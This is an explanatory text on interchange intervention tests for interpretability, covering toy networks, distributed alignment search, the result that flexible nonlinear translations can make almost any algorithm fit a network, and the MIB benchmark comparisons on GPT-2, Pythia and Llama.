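This is called an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with an algorithm that predicts the result. Neither input adds up to 14, so an output of 14 is probably not a coincidence.

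Three invented networks show what the test can detect. Each has two neurons between input and output, and all three add perfectly.

| | First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Output after swapping the first neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network P | x + y | z | Sum of the neurons | 14 |
| Network Q | y + z | x | Sum of the neurons | 12 |
| Network R | x + y + 3z | x + y − z | Half the sum of the neurons | 13 |

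Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For the first neuron of Network P, it is 100%. For Network Q, a swap gives the predicted output only when x − z is the same in both inputs, which happens 6.7% of the time if the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9. Choosing other neurons would not make the hypothesis true of Network Q, because the network has already added y to z and no later step can recover x + y.

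Network R also fails when we swap single neurons, but it does encode s and w across both neurons. If the neurons' values are a and b, then s = (a + 3b)/4 and w = (a − b)/4. We can compute s and w from a and b, swap s, and convert back to neuron values. The neurons then hold 24 and 4, and the output is 14.

Trained networks usually resemble Network R. In one task, a network sees two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report that no grouping of a trained network's neurons matched this algorithm, but that the algorithm did match after the hidden state was rotated. Researchers find such rotations with distributed alignment search (DAS), which gradually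 adjusts a rotation so that more swaps give the output the algorithm predicts.

### What the test adds to a single intervention

If patching a component moves an answer from "Berlin" toward "Paris", the component affects the answer. An interchange test checks a claim about what the component does. It compares the network's output with the output the algorithm predicts for each pair of inputs, including pairs for which the swap should change nothing. If the base and the source are always the same input, the score is ordinary accuracy. Networks P and Q both have perfect ordinary accuracy, so distinguishing them requires swaps between different inputs.

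The test also allows an approximate fit. In Geiger and colleagues' definition of approximate abstraction, researchers choose a probability for each intervention, a measure of the distance between the two results, a way to summarize the distances (for instance, their average), and a cutoff for an acceptable fit.

Whether an algorithm is accurate enough depends on how its error is measured and what it is used for. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, an algorithm rounds two whole numbers down to multiples of ten before adding them, and they compare its answer with the true sum rounded down in the same way. The algorithm is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens 45% of the time, and it is exactly right in the other 55% of cases. Its average error is therefore 4.5, and its worst error is 10. That might be acceptable for estimating a budget, but not for checking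 a bill.

Erik Jenner explains in a post on the Alignment Forum that interchange tests compare only outputs, so even a score of 100% doesn't prove that the full equation holds. An algorithm can include invented steps that never affect its output, and no swap will reveal them. More than one algorithm can also get a perfect score on the same network, as the tiny XOR networks have already shown. For example, a network that keeps x, y and z in three separate neurons until the last step would score 100% for "adds x and y first" and for "adds y and z first".

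### Testing a claim about attention

To test a heatmap this way, we must turn it into an algorithm. "The score was negative because attention fell on 'dreadful'" might become an algorithm that finds the key word, then scores the text by that word alone. The attention weights would hold the position of the key word. If we take weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 from a text whose key word comes first and put them into "film was dreadful", the algorithm predicts a score of 0.5, because "film" is neutral. Model A gives 0.39 and Model B gives 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.15, the algorithm passes for Model A and fails for Model B.

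The test is more useful for an attention head in a transformer. Suppose someone claims that the weights of a copying head say where to copy from, while its value vectors carry the name. We can use two invented texts:

- Base: "Ms Okafor thanked Dr Lindqvist. Everyone greeted Ms", which the model continues with "Okafor".
- Source: "Dr Moreau thanked Ms Haddad. Everyone greeted Ms", which it continues with "Haddad".

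We copy only the head's attention weights at the final "Ms" from the source run to the base run. These weights point to the fifth word, which is "Lindqvist" in the base text. If the claim is right, the model should then answer "Lindqvist", which neither run would have produced on its own. If we copy the head's whole output instead, the model should answer "Haddad". If the answer stays "Okafor" both times, either this head doesn't copy the name or other heads copy it too.

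Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested a related claim about four heads in GPT-2 small as part of *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. In the task with John and Mary, these heads lower the score of the name that appears twice, so the model outputs "Mary". The algorithm has one variable for which name was repeated and another for its position. When the researchers could assign only whole heads to these variables, the best match was three heads for the position and one for the name. Using directions within the heads' outputs instead reduced the average squared error in the algorithm's predictions from 2.45 to 2.20 for the position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name, which suggests that a whole head is too coarse a unit here.

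### Almost any network fits almost any algorithm

Translating Network R's neurons took one line of algebra, but nothing in the definition requires the translation to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible translation is allowed, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
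2. Different inputs always produce different hidden states, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

For example, suppose another network adds three numbers. Its hidden state contains x, y and z in some scrambled code, and we don't know how it adds them. A sufficiently flexible translation can decode the input [1, 3, 5] from the hidden state and calculate s = 4, then do the same for [4, 5, 6] to get s = 9. After the swap, s is 9 and w is 5. The translation can map these values back to the hidden state the network would have for [4, 5, 5], so the network outputs 14, as predicted.

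The translation calculated s and relied on the network only for addition. The same method would also seem to confirm that the network adds y and z first. It fails on network Q because Q violates the second assumption, but large networks probably seldom violate it. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random parameters almost certainly keep all the information about their input.

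The proof shows only that a suitable translation exists. To see whether training can find one, Sutter and colleagues compared using no translation, linear translations like those in DAS, and nonlinear translations computed by a separate, reversible neural network. They tested a small three-layer network that was over 99% accurate on the task with two pairs of objects. With linear translations, the score for the obvious algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer, so a researcher might have concluded that the two comparisons were no longer there. With nonlinear translations, the score was nearly perfect in every layer. It even exceeded 80% on untrained networks with random parameters, where guessing would score about 50% because the answer is only yes or no.

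Of the Pythia language models tested on the task with John and Mary, only the two larger ones, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned it. Yet with nonlinear translations, the algorithm fit untrained models of every size perfectly. For the largest model, the most complex translation scored almost 100% throughout training, although the model only began to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps.

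If a network can't do a task, no algorithm can explain how the network does it. The ability must have come from the translation, so a high score alone is not evidence about the network. However, the experiments don't show that every algorithm will fit in practice. One algorithm for the pairs task copies the first object and then does everything else in one step. It stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of translation, probably because the nonlinear ones were still too small.

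### Restricting the translation

Most researchers allow only linear translations. This is reasonable because the next layer usually starts by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix, so it can easily use a linearly encoded variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies that found such variables for arithmetic, sentiment and factual recall, among other things. In 2025 they knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model encodes nonlinearly.

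That evidence is weaker than it sounds because the studies looked for variables with linear tools. Small recurrent networks that repeat a sequence use a nonlinear code, in which a vector's direction gives the symbol and its rough size gives the symbol's place in the sequence. Sutter and colleagues object that we can't use a method that assumes how networks encode information to find out how they encode it.

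A linear translation can also be misleading. Suppose Network T has two neurons, x + y + z and x + y − z, and outputs the first one unchanged. Half the sum of the neurons is s, and half the difference is w. If we swap s between our two inputs and translate back, the first neuron holds 14, and so does the output. The algorithm scores 100% on all inputs, although the first neuron already holds the answer and the second has no effect on the output. We could catch this by disabling the second neuron. When Sun and Toneva define representations, they allow only linear maps that never make a vector longer. This keeps a map from amplifying a faint trace of information, but it wouldn't exclude Network T.

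### New inputs, simpler translations and untrained controls

A translation that has only memorized the right results should fail on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored low. But the translations that fit untrained networks did work on new examples of the kind they were trained on. So a test needs inputs that differ from the training inputs in some way that matters, not just a random held-out sample.

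We could also penalize complicated translations. Researchers who used probes had the same problem, since a powerful probe can learn a task by itself. They proposed measures such as the number of bits it takes to describe the probe, but never agreed on how to weigh accuracy against complexity. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide, for example, whether a linear translation that scores 90% is better evidence than a slightly nonlinear one that scores 98%. They recommend deciding case by case.

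Trying the same kind of translation on an untrained copy of the network seems more practical, because it doesn't require deciding how much to penalize complexity. For the largest Pythia model, the most complex translation did as well on the untrained copy as on the trained one, so its score isn't evidence of what the model learned. Linear translations came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's own performance did. The comparison isn't foolproof, because even linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they had learned part of the task.

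Developers can avoid searching for an alignment by choosing one first and training the network to respond correctly to swaps. The Stanford AI Lab calls this interchange intervention training. It can produce a network that an algorithm describes well, but it doesn't explain a network already trained in the ordinary way.

### An older argument about computation

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in 1988. He argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, and a rock is in slightly different physical states at three successive moments. We can label the first and third physical states "A" and the second "B". Under these labels, the rock has gone through A, B, A, and with other labels, it would run any other automaton. If this counts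 as computing, we learn nothing about a brain or a laptop by saying that it computes something.

A common answer is that the labels describe only what happened, while a computer would also have responded correctly in situations that didn't arise. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes the related argument that a wall's moving molecules don't produce independent outputs in response to different inputs, however we label them. David Chalmers also requires the system to have separate parts that match the parts of the computation, with the same causal relations among them.

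These answers address the rock example, but not Sutter and colleagues' result. Their translations give the right outputs for inputs and swaps that the network never encountered in training. They also divide the hidden state into separate parts, although these parts exist only in the translated version. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore say that a system implements a computation only relative to a class of permitted translations, and they leave open which class to use.

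One of their own examples shows how hard the choice is. A circuit for the task with two pairs calculates the whole answer in one step from all four objects. It also compares the first pair, but doesn't use the result. A simple reversible translation turns this circuit into the obvious algorithm with two comparisons, much as in Network T. But overwriting a value in the original circuit wouldn't be enough to "set" the first comparison. We would have to rewrite the rule for calculating the answer, which is a good reason to deny that the circuit makes and uses two comparisons. More generally, a translation shouldn't have to carry out the algorithm itself to find it in the network.

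### Which methods find the right variables

MIB compares methods for locating an algorithm's variables in small language models. One of its algorithms adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25, which equals 42, and 0 for 30 + 47. If we copy the carry from the second problem into the first, the algorithm's answer becomes 32, and the test is whether the model's answer does too.

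The table gives interchange intervention accuracy averaged over layers in Llama-3.1 8B. The multiple-choice algorithm finds the position of the correct answer and then retrieves its letter.

| Method | Position of the right answer | Letter of the right answer | A city's country | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole hidden state | 46% | 77% | 47% | 35% |
| Select neurons | 66% | 86% | 53% | 47% |
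| Select sparse autoencoder features | 58% | 80% | 50% | 38% |
| DAS | 77% | 94% | 58% | 54% |

DAS generally did best, which isn't surprising, because it is the only one of these methods that builds its features from the algorithm's predictions. The others start from existing features and use the predictions only to choose among them. Sparse autoencoders were disappointing because their features did no better than plain neurons. Mueller and colleagues tested the methods only on questions that the models answered correctly, so the results don't explain why models make mistakes.

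The carry was hard to find with any method. DAS reached 65% in Llama's best layer, and the results for Gemma-2 2B were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable or may encode it nonlinearly. The first possibility is plausible, since Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded in 2025 that language models do arithmetic with "a bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm. DAS largely failed even though it was trained to fit the carry algorithm, which is reassuring because it shows that linear translations can't make just any algorithm fit.

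Later in 2025, a competition built on MIB invited new methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team entered this part of the competition, with two methods that add nonlinear steps to DAS. On facts about cities, the simpler method raised Llama's average scores from 75% to 84% for the continent, from 58% to 70% for the country and from 63% to 72% for the language. It didn't improve the score for the carry. Arad and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues' result and warn that the more flexible method might find variables that aren't in the model. Running both methods on an untrained copy of Llama would show how much of the improvement comes from the translation.
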